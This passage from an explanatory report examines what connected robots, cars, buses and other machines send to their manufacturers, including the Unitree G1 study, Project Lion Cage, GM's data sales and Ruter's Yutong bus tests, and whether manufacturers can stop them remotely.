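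The higher figures may come from misreading a "delivery rate", which Linux, the G1's operating system, can report for a connection. This rate estimates how fast the connection carried its most recent data and ignores the pauses between messages. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* uses the same term for its figure of 1.03 megabits per second. At that speed, one status report would take about 0.04 seconds to send, and the connection could then be quiet for five minutes. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't say how it measured the rate.

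If the byte counts are right, the robot was not sending continuous video or phone-quality speech to the main server during those ten minutes, because 2.5 kilobits per second is too little for either. Two or three status reports add up to at most 14 kilobytes, and the description of the reports doesn't explain the other 170 or so. The byte counts also leave out the voice chat service's separate connection to a third server. A person who talks to a robot would expect some of the conversation to go to such a service, but the study doesn't establish what the service sent or kept.

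The lead author has a commercial interest in the conclusions, since both papers end by recommending AI security agents of the kind his company, Alias Robotics, develops. The longer paper compares using such robots to installing "a foreign intelligence collection platform", which goes well beyond what the capture showed. However, the same authors also call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. CIIRC notes that the public evidence rests mainly on these two papers and that nobody has replicated the findings at scale across software versions.

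### Unitree's reply

Unitree published a statement on 29 September 2025, nine days after Makris and Finisterre, who co-wrote the shorter paper, disclosed security flaws in several of its robots. According to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the company said that its robots are offline by default and go online only after the customer has set up and authorised a connection. It said that the robots may then send basic information, such as the serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or in the customer's own country, and that Unitree collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

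The reply is compatible with much of what the researchers saw. A G1 can't use a Wi-Fi network until somebody gives it the password, but after that its services can connect by themselves within seconds of each start. The disagreement is over how much a customer agrees to by entering the password. Joint positions and a list of running services could count as "health status", but few customers would guess that the phrase covers them.

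The two sides also disagree about where the data goes. The researchers describe the servers as Chinese, while Unitree says it uses regional servers. The settings the researchers published list one server for China and a separate default. This fits Unitree's account but doesn't show where either server is. The study also seems too sweeping when it reports no evidence of a privacy policy, because Unitree (2022) had published one for its app and services more than three years earlier. That doesn't settle whether the policy properly disclosed the G1's reports.

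Unitree said in the same statement that it had completed most of the fixes, so a current G1 may behave differently from the one in the study. It may also have new problems. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported further flaws in August 2026, with no confirmed release that fixes them.

A company can support a robot without automatic reporting. In its privacy notice for Spot, a four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics describes service logs and performance data that "may be transmitted by you" to the company. By that description, the customer sends the data and can look at it or withhold it first.

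### The same robot on a mobile link

If the G1 had used only a mobile connection, its owner could have learned very little of this. On Wi-Fi, an owner can use a day's flow records to see which servers the robot contacts and how much data it actually transfers, and can act on that information. The longer paper recommends firewall rules and a separate network segment, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. These measures don't affect traffic on a mobile network.

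The researchers' own method would still have worked, because they read the data before it reached any network. But that method required deep access to the robot's software, which owners don't normally have, and the longer paper deliberately leaves out how the researchers got it.

An owner with the SIM contract in its own name could more easily have checked the usage total on the bill. Over a 30-day month, the three rates in the table come to about 40 megabytes, 810 megabytes and 330 gigabytes. The total would have been enough to rule out a constant 1.03 megabits per second, though it wouldn't show where the data went. If the manufacturer held the contract, it would get the bill instead of the owner.

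Unitree's defence depends on the customer entering a Wi-Fi password, a step that a mobile link would also remove. Customers who enter the password decide to connect the robot, even if they don't know everything that follows. A robot with an active SIM from the factory can be online before anyone makes that decision. The ZHAW Digital Futures Lab, at a Swiss university that owns a Unitree robot, was asked whether the robot might send data to China. It answered that the robot has no internet connection and so can't send data. That reasoning is sound for a robot with only Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but the owner of an A3 couldn't be sure it was offline just because it wasn't on Wi-Fi.

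Owners have a small reason to check even the G1 for a cellular connection. In their photographs of the circuit board, the researchers identified a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module but no cellular one. Yet their list of start-up programs includes "sim-apn-verifier", whose name suggests it checks a SIM card's network settings. The name alone is not evidence of a hidden connection, because the researchers had to reconstruct the list after failing to fully decrypt the original, and Unitree may use the same software on other models that do have a modem. An owner who wants to rely on the robot being offline could ask Unitree what the program is for and whether any version of the G1 has a cellular module.

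## What do cars send over their own connections, and can owners stop it?

Most new cars leave the factory with a built-in cellular connection, which the Unitree G1 appears to lack. A telematics control unit, the computer that holds the cellular module, links the car to the manufacturer's servers, often before the buyer has picked it up. The unit gathers readings from the car's other computers and sends them on a schedule or after an event such as a crash.

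### What the unit sends

A car can report its location using very little data. It calculates its position from satellite signals, which it only receives, and the telematics unit sends the result over the mobile network. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) of collecting drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds. At that rate, an hour's drive produces 1,200 points. If each point took 50 bytes, they would total 60 kilobytes, far less than a typical photograph but enough to show which clinic or church the driver visited.

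GM's records of driving behaviour included every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, according to *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, the law firm Hunton's summary of the complaint.

Manufacturers also collect reports on faults and wear, which help them warn drivers and plan recalls. China has standardised much of this reporting for electric cars. *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles* (Creemers and Lee, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, describes a Chinese state platform that records 61 indicators for each vehicle, including its location, route, mileage and engine function. The platform covers vehicles built since 2017, and European manufacturers have confirmed that the cars they sell in China are included.

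Cameras and microphones produce far more data. The NIO ES8, a Chinese electric SUV, has seven 8-megapixel outside cameras, and NIO claims they can recognise a person 223 metres away. It also has a cabin microphone and a small camera near the mirror that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Creemers and Lee note that NIO mentions this camera in the manual but doesn't highlight it in its marketing.

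In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Miller (2026) argues that more autonomous cars need camera and laser-scanner data about the roads they use. In the privacy notice for its autonomous driving project, NIO promises to anonymise the raw data in Frankfurt and says it may then transfer the data to Shanghai. The raw data therefore reaches NIO's systems before anyone removes faces or number plates.

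A car can also record something without sending it. In September 2026, Norwegian soldiers on an exercise at Oslo airport found videos on the screens of their rental cars, at least two of them made by the Chinese brand Deepal. The videos showed who got in and out, the routes they took and the codes they used to open gates at military sites, according to an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle, *Chinese Cars Squeal On Norway's Military; Norway Yet To Confirm* (2026). The Home Guard could not rule out that a third party had received the footage, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Soldiers' gate codes were captured by dashcams they forgot to switch off* that there is no evidence that any of it left the cars.

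The mobile operator's usage records could help settle that question, because an hour of video at 4 megabits per second uses 1.8 gigabytes of data. But neither the Home Guard, which operated the cars, nor the rental company, which owned them, would normally receive those records.

### Project Lion Cage

Project Lion Cage was a long study of a NIO ES8 owned by Tor Indstøy, who works on risk and threat intelligence at the Norwegian mobile operator Telenor. Indstøy wanted to replace rumours about cameras and microphones in cars with facts. *Lion Cage* (Indstøy and Tjomsland, 2025), a set of slides, describes a team of about ten experts and two and a half years of data from the car. In June 2026, Indstøy told a British parliamentary committee that the work had lasted three years and that the team had also examined two buses and, for the Norwegian government, four other cars (Business and Trade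 Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

The team searched for the car's radio signals, intercepted its transmitter, tried to break into its systems and read patents and Chinese message boards. For some of the work, they isolated the car in a mine deep below Sandvika, near Oslo. Rock blocks mobile signals, so any transmission they picked up there would have come from the car or their own equipment. But a car without a network can't reach its usual servers, so the mine would have been more useful for studying the car's radios than for counting the destinations it contacts. That count comes from a seven-month log.

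Indstøy and Tjomsland found that the car sent and received data at all hours, even when it appeared to be switched off. The time of day and the car's location made little difference. They also found that 70% of the packets used strong encryption and a protocol they didn't recognise.

### What the 90% figure counts

The project's most widely repeated finding is that about 90% of the car's data went to China. In the slides, the figure refers to "data packages", but at the hearing, the committee's chair spoke of 90% of the data and asked whether it went to a server in Beijing hosted by the Chinese company Tencent. Indstøy confirmed this.

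Creemers and Lee, who had help from the project's researchers, give a more detailed account, in which the figure is a share of requests. The team logged more than 200,000 DNS requests over the seven months, or about one every 90 seconds, and almost 90% of them led to servers in China. Most were connected with the car's map system, which was checking for new versions. The report also attributes 90% of all requests to a single unencrypted file, which the car repeatedly downloaded from a NIO site on Tencent's Beijing server. The researchers did not work out what the file was for.

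A country's share of requests can be very different from its share of data. If each of the roughly 180,000 requests to China had taken 500 bytes, they would have totaled 90 megabytes. One hour-long video upload would have been twenty times as large, and could have needed only one DNS request.

Most of the requests were GET requests, which a device uses to fetch something from a server. The team identified only one POST request, the type that devices normally use to send data. A GET request still gives the server the car's internet address and the time, and it can include a few details such as a software version. But the 90% figure mostly describes cars repeatedly checking for new maps, which is much less worrying than uploading camera footage.

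The slides' two percentages are also hard to reconcile with this account. If 90% of all packets went to China and 70% of all packets were encrypted, then at least 60% of all packets must have been both encrypted and sent to China. But Creemers and Lee describe the Chinese traffic as mostly unencrypted. The most likely explanation is that the 90% counts requests and the 70% counts packets. If so, the readable part of the traffic was largely harmless, and the encrypted part remains unexplained. Lion Cage did not show that the car sent video or conversations to China, but it could not rule that out.

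A server's name is also a poor guide to where it is. The destinations Indstøy and Tjomsland list include the well-known Chinese websites baidu.com, sina.com and qq.com. The requests to qq.com, which belongs to Tencent, went to computers in Sweden owned by the American company Akamai. Devices often contact a popular website to check that they are online, which might explain why a car in Norway would contact a Chinese search engine. Other traffic went to Amazon's servers in Germany, which handled route planning and software updates.

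Indstøy told the Business and Trade Committee that NIO later reprogrammed the car to use a rented server in Frankfurt. This may well be an improvement for European drivers, and it suggests that public testing can influence a manufacturer. But it also shows how little control the owner has, since NIO was able to redirect the traffic remotely and could presumably do so again. The data may also be sent on from Frankfurt, because NIO's privacy policy, as quoted by Creemers and Lee, allows transfers of personal data to countries where the company or its suppliers operate, including the United States and China, subject to European data protection law.

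The project also concluded that somebody could use the car to collect data on its surroundings. Part of the evidence is that, according to Indstøy and Tjomsland, the maker of a camera component gathers images from products that contain it and displays them on its own map. This would give another company a view from the car, much as a module maker can have its own link to a robot. It supports the claim that the car could serve as a surveillance device, but does not show whether NIO or the Chinese government has used it as one.

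### Do Chinese cars behave differently?

In *Evaluating Data Security in Chinese Drones and Smart Vehicles*, Creemers and Lee studied two Chinese carmakers, BYD and NIO, and the drone maker DJI for the China Knowledge Network, which the Dutch foreign ministry funds. They concluded that the cars "do not seem to have glaring cyber or data security vulnerabilities", and that the weaknesses researchers had found were typical of such products regardless of the vendor's nationality. The network's secretariat put it more strongly in a two-page summary with the same title (2025), reporting "no clear evidence of systematic espionage capabilities".

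The summary's wording is easy to misread. The full report found no evidence that anyone had built the cars for spying or used them that way. But a car with outside cameras, a modem and remote updates has most of what a spy would need, and the report accepts that Chinese intelligence services face few independent legal constraints.

The report is also a weaker check on Lion Cage than an independent test would be, because its NIO section relies on Lion Cage's data from the same car. For BYD, it draws mainly on certificates, suppliers' descriptions and the company's statements, which don't fully agree. BYD's European head said in May 2024 that no data would leave Europe, but the company's privacy policy allows transfers to countries such as China if they comply with European law. Creemers and Lee call their case studies "very limited".

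The evidence on DJI is better because several American and European organisations have audited its drones. None of these audits found unauthorised transmissions to unexpected parties, but a 2018 audit found that DJI's phone apps looked up servers in mainland China and Hong Kong.

Creemers and Lee also argue that systematic spying would be against China's own interests. Chinese intelligence chiefs must expect foreign experts to examine exported cars closely, and proof of such spying would quickly shut those cars out of rich markets. BYD alone employs more than 700,000 people, so the damage at home would be severe. This is a good reason to doubt that China uses every exported car for surveillance, but a weaker reason to doubt that it uses a few carefully chosen ones. Ten experts needed years to examine one car, and a manufacturer could limit an unusual upload to one vehicle on one afternoon.

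Madeline Carr, a professor who appeared at the same hearing as Indstøy, told the committee it was unsurprising that a car would send data back to its manufacturer, and called this "a vehicle data flow" rather than a Chinese one. China faces the same problem with American cars. Carr said Tesla needs to send data to the United States from the cars it sells in China, and is taking part in a Chinese experiment near Shanghai meant to allow such transfers without breaking Chinese law.

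Despite Carr's point, some destinations are safer for the data than others, because governments differ in how easily they can compel a company to hand it over. But an owner who buys a European or American car to avoid being tracked may only have changed which company tracks them.

### General Motors and the insurers

The best-documented misuse of car data involves GM, whose OnStar service offered a feature called Smart Driver. GM promoted it as a way for people to improve their driving. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process and sold location and driving records without drivers' consent. Buyers included the data brokers LexisNexis and Verisk, according to TechCrunch's *The FTC's data-sharing order against GM is finally settled*. The FTC also alleged that insurers used the resulting reports to set prices and refuse cover.

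The FTC finalised its order on 14 January 2026, a date that comes from MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). For five years, GM may not give location or driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile such reports. The rest of the order lasts for 20 years. As the Federal Trade Commission summarises it, GM must:

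- get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services;
- let all US consumers ask for a copy of their data and request its deletion;
- let them switch off the collection of precise locations, if the car has the technology to do so;
- let them opt out of the collection of location and driving-behaviour data, with limited exceptions.

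After the FTC's order, GM agreed on 29 October 2026 to pay $220 million to settle a case brought by 36 state attorneys general, who said it had enrolled millions of people in Smart Driver between 2016 and 2024. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the settlement also requires express consent. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the case concerned nearly 10.3 million drivers, so the payment is about $21 per driver. *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026) notes that GM had agreed earlier in the year to pay California $12.75 million.

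These cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. The cases are still much stronger evidence of harm than anything in the NIO study, because they concern identifiable buyers and a known use of the data.

GM sold the data after it had reached the company's own servers. A driver who had recorded and decrypted every message from the car would therefore have seen only reports to GM, which a customer of a connected service might expect. An owner can prevent that kind of sale only by stopping the collection or by having enforceable rights over what the company does with the data afterwards.

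### What owners can switch off

GM's customers now have the most clearly defined choices, because the FTC's order sets them out. According to TechCrunch, GM asks for consent at the dealership when someone buys a new car, and links the OnStar system to that car's identification number. A buyer who says no should avoid the data collection that requires consent. But GM may never ask the buyer's partner or a later owner.

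The opt-out also covers less than disconnecting the car would. The FTC's summary mentions location and driving behaviour, so opting out may not stop reports on faults or the battery. Some older models may not have the switch for precise location, because it depends on the car's hardware.

Cancelling a subscription doesn't necessarily close the connection either. In 2011, OnStar told customers that it would keep the data link to their cars open after they cancelled, unless they asked it to close the link. It dropped the plan within days, after several US senators objected. The episode is old, but it shows why an owner who cancels should ask whether the modem is off as well as whether the services have ended.

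Tesla lets owners stop some or all of the data their cars send. On the car's touchscreen, they can turn off sharing of data such as the camera clips Tesla uses to improve its driver-assistance software. The car stays connected and can still send diagnostic data and receive updates.

Tesla owners who want to stop all collection of vehicle data must ask the company to deactivate the car's connectivity, according to its privacy notice. They then lose over-the-air updates, the phone app's remote functions, internet radio, voice commands and online search for destinations. Tesla also warns that it won't be able to notify them of faults in real time, and that the car may suffer "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". The warning is partly fair, because a car that can't receive a software fix over the air must go to a workshop for it. But it is so broad that it may well discourage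 people who could manage with an offline car. Owners who do go ahead have to take Tesla's word that the connection is off.

Some owners disconnect the telematics unit themselves by pulling its fuse or unplugging it. On several recent Toyotas, owners report in online forums that this also disables the hands-free microphone and one of the front speakers, because Toyota routed their sound through the same unit, though a microphone doesn't need a mobile connection. The effects vary by model, and some companies sell adapter cables that restore the sound. More seriously, disconnecting the unit can also disable automatic emergency calls.

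It is less clear how disconnecting the modem affects a car's warranty. US law generally prevents a manufacturer from making a warranty depend on using its own branded parts. The FTC advises drivers that a company must show another maker's part caused the damage before refusing to pay for a repair. By the same logic, unplugging a modem shouldn't void the warranty on the brakes. But the FTC's advice concerns replacement parts, and a manufacturer might argue that a battery failed because the car missed an update or a warning. An owner who wants to disconnect the modem would be wise to get the manufacturer's position in writing first and to keep a record of updates that a workshop installs.

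Even detailed privacy settings can leave owners unable to stop one transmission. DJI lets drone owners stop sharing app performance data, and keeps photos and flight logs private unless the user chooses to share them. But Creemers and Lee report that users of its consumer app can't turn off the location check that updates the map of restricted airspace. DJI says the app randomly shifts the position by up to 10 kilometres before sending it. Separate settings are more informative than a single switch marked "privacy", because the owner learns which transmission remains and why.

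*Smartphones on wheels*, a study by the Polish research institute OSW, describes a Chinese proposal for a one-click mode that would stop a car from sending data out of the vehicle. This would be much easier than working through menus or contacting customer service. Its value would depend on whether it switched off the modem or only changed a software setting, which an update could reverse.

Whichever setting they choose, owners have few ways to check that it worked. They can ask the manufacturer for a copy of their data, and finding no new locations after the opt-out date would be reassuring, but the copy comes from the company they are trying to check. The mobile operator's records would be independent, but owners can't normally get them. Indstøy told the committee that operators have no duty to warn anyone if they see somebody trying to interfere with a car remotely, and that Norway's rules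 don't currently allow them to give such a warning.

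## Can a manufacturer stop or change a machine that someone else runs?

NIO changed Indstøy's car remotely when it moved the car's traffic from Beijing to Frankfurt. Few owners would mind that, but they would object if a manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, used the same link to stop the car. A city that buys hundreds of buses from one company has more reason to worry, because one command could affect every bus.

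Showing that a manufacturer can stop or change a machine someone else runs requires finding a working path from the manufacturer's servers to a part the machine can't run without. To show that the manufacturer has used that path, somebody has to find a machine that was stopped or changed through it. Intent is harder to show than either, because passengers can't tell a bus that broke down after a faulty update from one that somebody switched off on purpose.

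### Two buses in a mine

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, took two electric buses into a mine at Sandvika to cut them off from mobile networks. It tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Indstøy and Tjomsland of Project Lion Cage supported the test, according to Bus-News' *Norway Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*.

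Ruter wanted to know whether anyone could use the buses for surveillance. It found that their cameras have no internet connection, so they can't send out images or video.

Ruter tested electric buses from VDL and Yutong, partly to find out whether anyone could interfere with them remotely. The VDL bus can't receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* calls it "not that interesting". The Yutong bus can receive them through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Yutong has direct access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, including access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

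Some of the coverage dropped the words "in theory", including the headline of Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Ruter describes finding access to the controls, but not stopping a bus remotely. At least ten years ago, the American security researcher Charlie Miller remotely made a Jeep Cherokee drive off the road, as Carr reminded the Business and Trade Committee. That is stronger evidence of capability, although it concerns an outside attacker and a different vehicle.

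The Romanian SIM suggests that the bus roams in Norway, so Ruter would probably need help from whoever holds the SIM contract to get the connection's records.

Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the newspaper Aftenposten that the results were "not as bad as I had feared". The bus's systems are not closely integrated and have only one outside connection, so Ruter can cut a bus off by removing its SIM card. It is also developing a firewall and a way to delay incoming updates. Ruter compares the buses' functions to those of a 2016 car and expects later models to be harder to isolate.

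Experts also found vulnerabilities outside the two buses, in a Chinese software update platform whose customers include Yutong. The platform's provider has since fixed them. An intruder who took over such a platform might reach many operators' vehicles without the manufacturer's help, so the risk would remain even if operators could trust Yutong completely.

*Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, criticises Ruter for comparing a new, highly connected bus with an older one that had no such features, instead of with a modern European bus. This is a fair objection to any claim that Chinese buses are more dangerous than European ones, since the older bus doesn't take remote updates but Mercedes now offers them on its eIntouro. The objection doesn't affect what Ruter found on the Yutong.

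### Yutong's denial

Yutong told the newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses is "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the telematics unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It said over-the-air updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and it installs them only with the operator's explicit approval.

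Ruter told the Associated Press that nobody can operate the buses remotely. The Danish transport company Movia said that Norwegian advisers had presented findings showing that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. But a manufacturer doesn't need to steer a bus to stop it. An electric bus can't move if the computer that manages its battery disconnects the battery, and Ruter said Yutong could reach the battery and power supply systems.

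The disagreement is therefore about propulsion. Yutong's statement could be literally true if no wire connects the telematics unit to the motor, even if the unit can send the motor messages through another computer, as happens in many vehicles. To settle this, an engineer would need to know which computers lie between the modem and the battery controls, and which messages they let through.

Yutong lets operators warm or cool a bus remotely before it starts work, which on an electric bus normally takes power from the main battery. Yutong says that operators manage this function and that the company has no direct access itself. An outside message received through the modem can therefore affect more than the driver's display, though this doesn't mean that a message can also cut the power.

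### The British letter

Ruter's findings came up in the British parliament in January 2026, when a member of the House of Lords said that officials had already confirmed a flaw that allowed remote interference, and that there was no evidence anyone had used it. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, the transport minister Lord Hendy replied that the questioner was "clearly in possession of information that I do not have" and that the government was still looking into the matter. Hendy's reply contradicts *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, which states that Britain had finished its investigation five days before he spoke and agreed with Ruter.

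The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the government's conclusion in a letter dated 22 May and published on 3 June. Parliament lists it as the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), and Beyond the Vote's summary (2026) quotes its main points. Just over 600 of England's 5,000 electric buses are Yutongs, which is about 12% of the electric buses and, according to the letter, about 2% of all buses in England.

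Alexander wrote that officials think the buses' update procedures meet the government's security expectations. These require that updates "are not undertaken remotely" and that staff install them in a workshop or garage. The government based its view on discussions and on assessments by the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves new vehicle types. The Confederation of Passenger Transport, the bus operators' trade association, said passengers had no cause for concern.

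On 9 June, six days after the letter was published, Indstøy gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee. "Those buses can be stopped or manipulated directly from China," he said. When an MP asked whether the Chinese government could therefore decide to turn off the country's buses, he said this was "evident".

His answer went further than Ruter's "in theory", and further than a test of one bus in Norway can support, since a British Yutong may have different software or settings. But Indstøy also described a component with a cellular modem that gives direct access to the battery or engine system. The letter, as quoted, doesn't mention this component. Alexander and Indstøy could both be right about the same bus, because Alexander described how updates are installed and Indstøy described what the modem can reach.

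The bus dealer's account makes this more likely. In routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025), the British dealer, Pelican, says it introduced the rule about in-person updates earlier in 2025. Pelican also needs the operator's written permission for each update. It says over-the-air updates are not available on vehicles sold in Britain, but adds that operators who dislike the over-the-air functions can unplug the SIM card to stop the bus from receiving any data, so the buses evidently still have a working connection.

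In *China and the UK economy* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for stronger regulation of data traffic between connected vehicles in Britain and foreign entities. The committee had a different name when it heard Indstøy.

### What a workshop rule leaves open

A manufacturer might be able to stop a bus without updating its software, by sending a command that the existing software carries out. Mechanics use diagnostic tools to read fault codes, but many of these tools can also restart a computer or switch a component on and off to test it. If a bus accepted such commands through its modem, somebody could use them to stop it remotely. Ruter says Yutong's access is for diagnostics as well as updates, so the commands that the bus accepts matter as much as where it gets its updates.

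What prevents a remote update also matters. The VDL bus has no remote update function, while Canberra's Yutong buses have one that is switched off. The ACT Legislative Assembly's *Sovereign control of Yutong buses* (2025), a minister's written answer, says that nobody has ever enabled it on the city's Yutongs and that Transport Canberra installs updates itself. That is reassuring as long as Transport Canberra controls the setting, but less so if the manufacturer can change it remotely. A dealer's procedure like Pelican's binds the dealer's staff, but it would not necessarily stop Yutong, or an intruder on Yutong's servers, from using a remote update path that still works.

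Singapore's transport authority said that the country's 20 Yutong buses have no over-the-air functions, and the transport minister said that authorised staff must plug in a cable to update public buses. In January 2026, the government said that independent technical assessments were under way. These assessments matter because much of the reassurance had come from the manufacturers.

Most official reviews have relied on documents. Movia commissioned a review from the consultancy EY and released it in September 2026. EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk, and gave Yutong 100% for software updates. But EY worked from questionnaires and paperwork and did not test a bus, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. The score shows that Yutong's documents describe the right procedures. Movia still plans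 to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reports.

Testing a British bus could answer the question that the letter leaves open. Engineers could put the bus in a shielded hall with its SIM connection active, link it to a test mobile network, send it the diagnostic requests that Yutong's servers can send, and see whether the battery computer acts on them. They would probably need Yutong's cooperation, because a well-designed bus should reject commands that don't come from the manufacturer's authenticated servers. If the bus rejected every command that could immobilise it, the government would have much better grounds for reassurance than an update procedure provides.

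Bus operators can remove a bus's SIM, an option many car owners lack. Ruter and Pelican both say this disconnects the bus, and Pelican says it has no effect on how the bus drives. The operator would lose remote heating and other connected services. It would also have to remove the SIM before a harmful command arrived, since doing so later would not necessarily restart a bus that had already shut down.

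Removing the SIM can't protect an operator from instructions already in the software, either. A mechanic who installs an update by cable normally can't read the code, and the code could include a condition that stops the vehicle months later. Researchers say they found something very similar in Polish trains.

### Machines that did stop

In 2022 several trains made by the Polish company Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why. At a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2023, the researchers reported that the trains' software locked a train under certain conditions, including when satellite positioning placed it at a competitor's workshop. They also found that pressing a sequence of buttons in the driver's cab unlocked the train.

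Newag denies that it built in such locks, has suggested that somebody else altered the software, and has sued the researchers and the workshop. If the researchers are right, the locks worked without any command from outside, so neither a firewall nor removing a SIM card would have stopped them. The operator's best protection would have been an independent examination of the software, which is how the researchers say they found the locks.

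One robot vacuum cleaner's failure did involve a network command, according to its owner. In a 2025 blog post, the engineer Harishankar Narayanan described monitoring an iLife A11's traffic on a home network and blocking the servers that collected its logs. The vacuum stopped working a few days later. A service centre returned it in working order more than once, but it failed again at home each time. Narayanan then took it apart and found a record of a remote command, timestamped at the time of one of the failures. The vacuum started again after Narayanan reversed the change made by the command.

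The command must have arrived over the home Wi-Fi, because Narayanan had not blocked the update servers. A rule blocking every outside connection would probably have kept the command out but also disabled the app's remote functions. That rule would not have worked on a vacuum with its own modem.

Narayanan took the command as a punishment for blocking the telemetry. But the company might have had an automatic rule that disabled any device that stopped reporting, or its servers might have wrongly flagged the silence as a fault. A log entry can show that a command arrived, but not whether a person sent it or why. The evidence is also only one owner's account of one machine.

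A third case shows why some owners want this power to exist. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied Ukrainian city. They took some of it as far as Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked the machines remotely and they would not start. CNN's account is second-hand, from a person familiar with the dealership, but the purpose of the lock is much clearer than in the other cases.

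The command probably reached the machines over their mobile connection, which worked far from any network the dealer ran. The dealer would not have wanted to block that connection, but the thieves could have tried to by disconnecting the modem before the command arrived. A company that can lock a stolen combine harvester can technically also lock one that a farmer has paid for, and the farmer has to rely on the company's rules and the law to prevent that.

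### Grading the cases

The table applies the three tests to these cases and to NIO's change of servers. "Owner" here includes the operator.

| Case | Channel | Capability | Use | Intent | Could the owner have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong bus in Oslo | Mobile link with a Romanian SIM | Partly shown: Ruter found access to power controls but reported no test stop | None reported | No evidence | Yes, by removing the SIM in time |
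| NIO ES8 in Norway | The car's remote connection | Shown for changing servers, not for stopping the car | Shown: NIO redirected the traffic | Not established | Only by disconnecting the car |
| Newag trains | Software on board, triggered by conditions such as location | Shown, according to the researchers | Reported: trains would not start | Disputed: Newag denies building in locks | Not with a network control |
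| iLife vacuum | Home Wi-Fi | Shown, according to the owner | Reported by one owner | Suspected by the owner | Probably, by blocking all outside traffic |
| John Deere machines | Probably a mobile link | Shown, if CNN's source is right | Reported second-hand | Fairly clear: to make stolen machines useless | The owner had no reason to |

The reported stoppages are better evidence than the bus test on whether a manufacturer can stop a machine that someone else runs. European, American and Chinese machines have stopped working because of something in their software or a command from outside. These cases don't show that Yutong has stopped a bus or plans to, and Movia said the Danish authorities had reported no cases of deactivated buses.

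Some warnings go beyond this evidence. Charles Parton, a former British diplomat who appeared alongside Indstøy, told the committee that it "would not be difficult" for China to shut off all of Britain's vehicles, because they all contain cellular modules. A module maker may well be able to disable its own modules, as Quectel's notice about Russia and Iran suggests. But it could stop a vehicle only if the vehicle's other computers accepted commands from the module or stopped working without it. That varies between models, and Parton did not cite a test.

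If a bus company suspects that a command caused a breakdown, a record of the commands sent to and from the vehicle could help prove it by showing whether one arrived just beforehand. Indstøy told MPs that the team can identify these commands in considerable detail when it isolates a vehicle. In normal service, however, the commands pass through mobile operators, and Indstøy knew of none that were actively using this information to protect the public.

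## How good is the evidence for undocumented radios?

Ruter can disconnect a Yutong bus by removing its SIM card because it knows the bus has one, but an operator can't disconnect a radio it doesn't know about. Since 2024, US politicians and officials have warned of such radios in port cranes, batteries and solar equipment. Most of these devices are simpler than a humanoid robot, but an unknown modem in a robot would cause its operator the same problem.

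### Unmonitored, misunderstood or undocumented

People sometimes call a documented radio "hidden" when they only mean that nobody was monitoring it. For example, the American company Enphase sells a gateway for home solar systems, the Envoy, which reports through the household's router or a cellular modem. A household with the modem can find out that it has one, but the router keeps no record of what the modem sends.

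In other cases the documents mention a connection, but the buyer doesn't understand what it involves. The Chinese battery maker CATL has announced that it uses "AI-powered risk monitoring" on its grid batteries after they go into service. Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), written for the US Department of Energy, explains that this requires the battery to communicate outside the utility's firewall. A buyer could easily read CATL's announcement without realising that. The laboratory also found that most installations have "poorly documented" interfaces for such monitoring.

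An undocumented radio is one that the product's documentation doesn't list. A radio can seem undocumented if someone has checked only some of the documents. For example, a battery may pass from its manufacturer to an integrator (a company that combines batteries, inverters and software into a complete system), then to an owner and finally to an operator. The integrator's contract might mention a modem that the operator's manual leaves out.

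### Two unnamed people

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. On 14 May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found unexplained communication equipment in some Chinese inverters. TechCentral republished the story in full.

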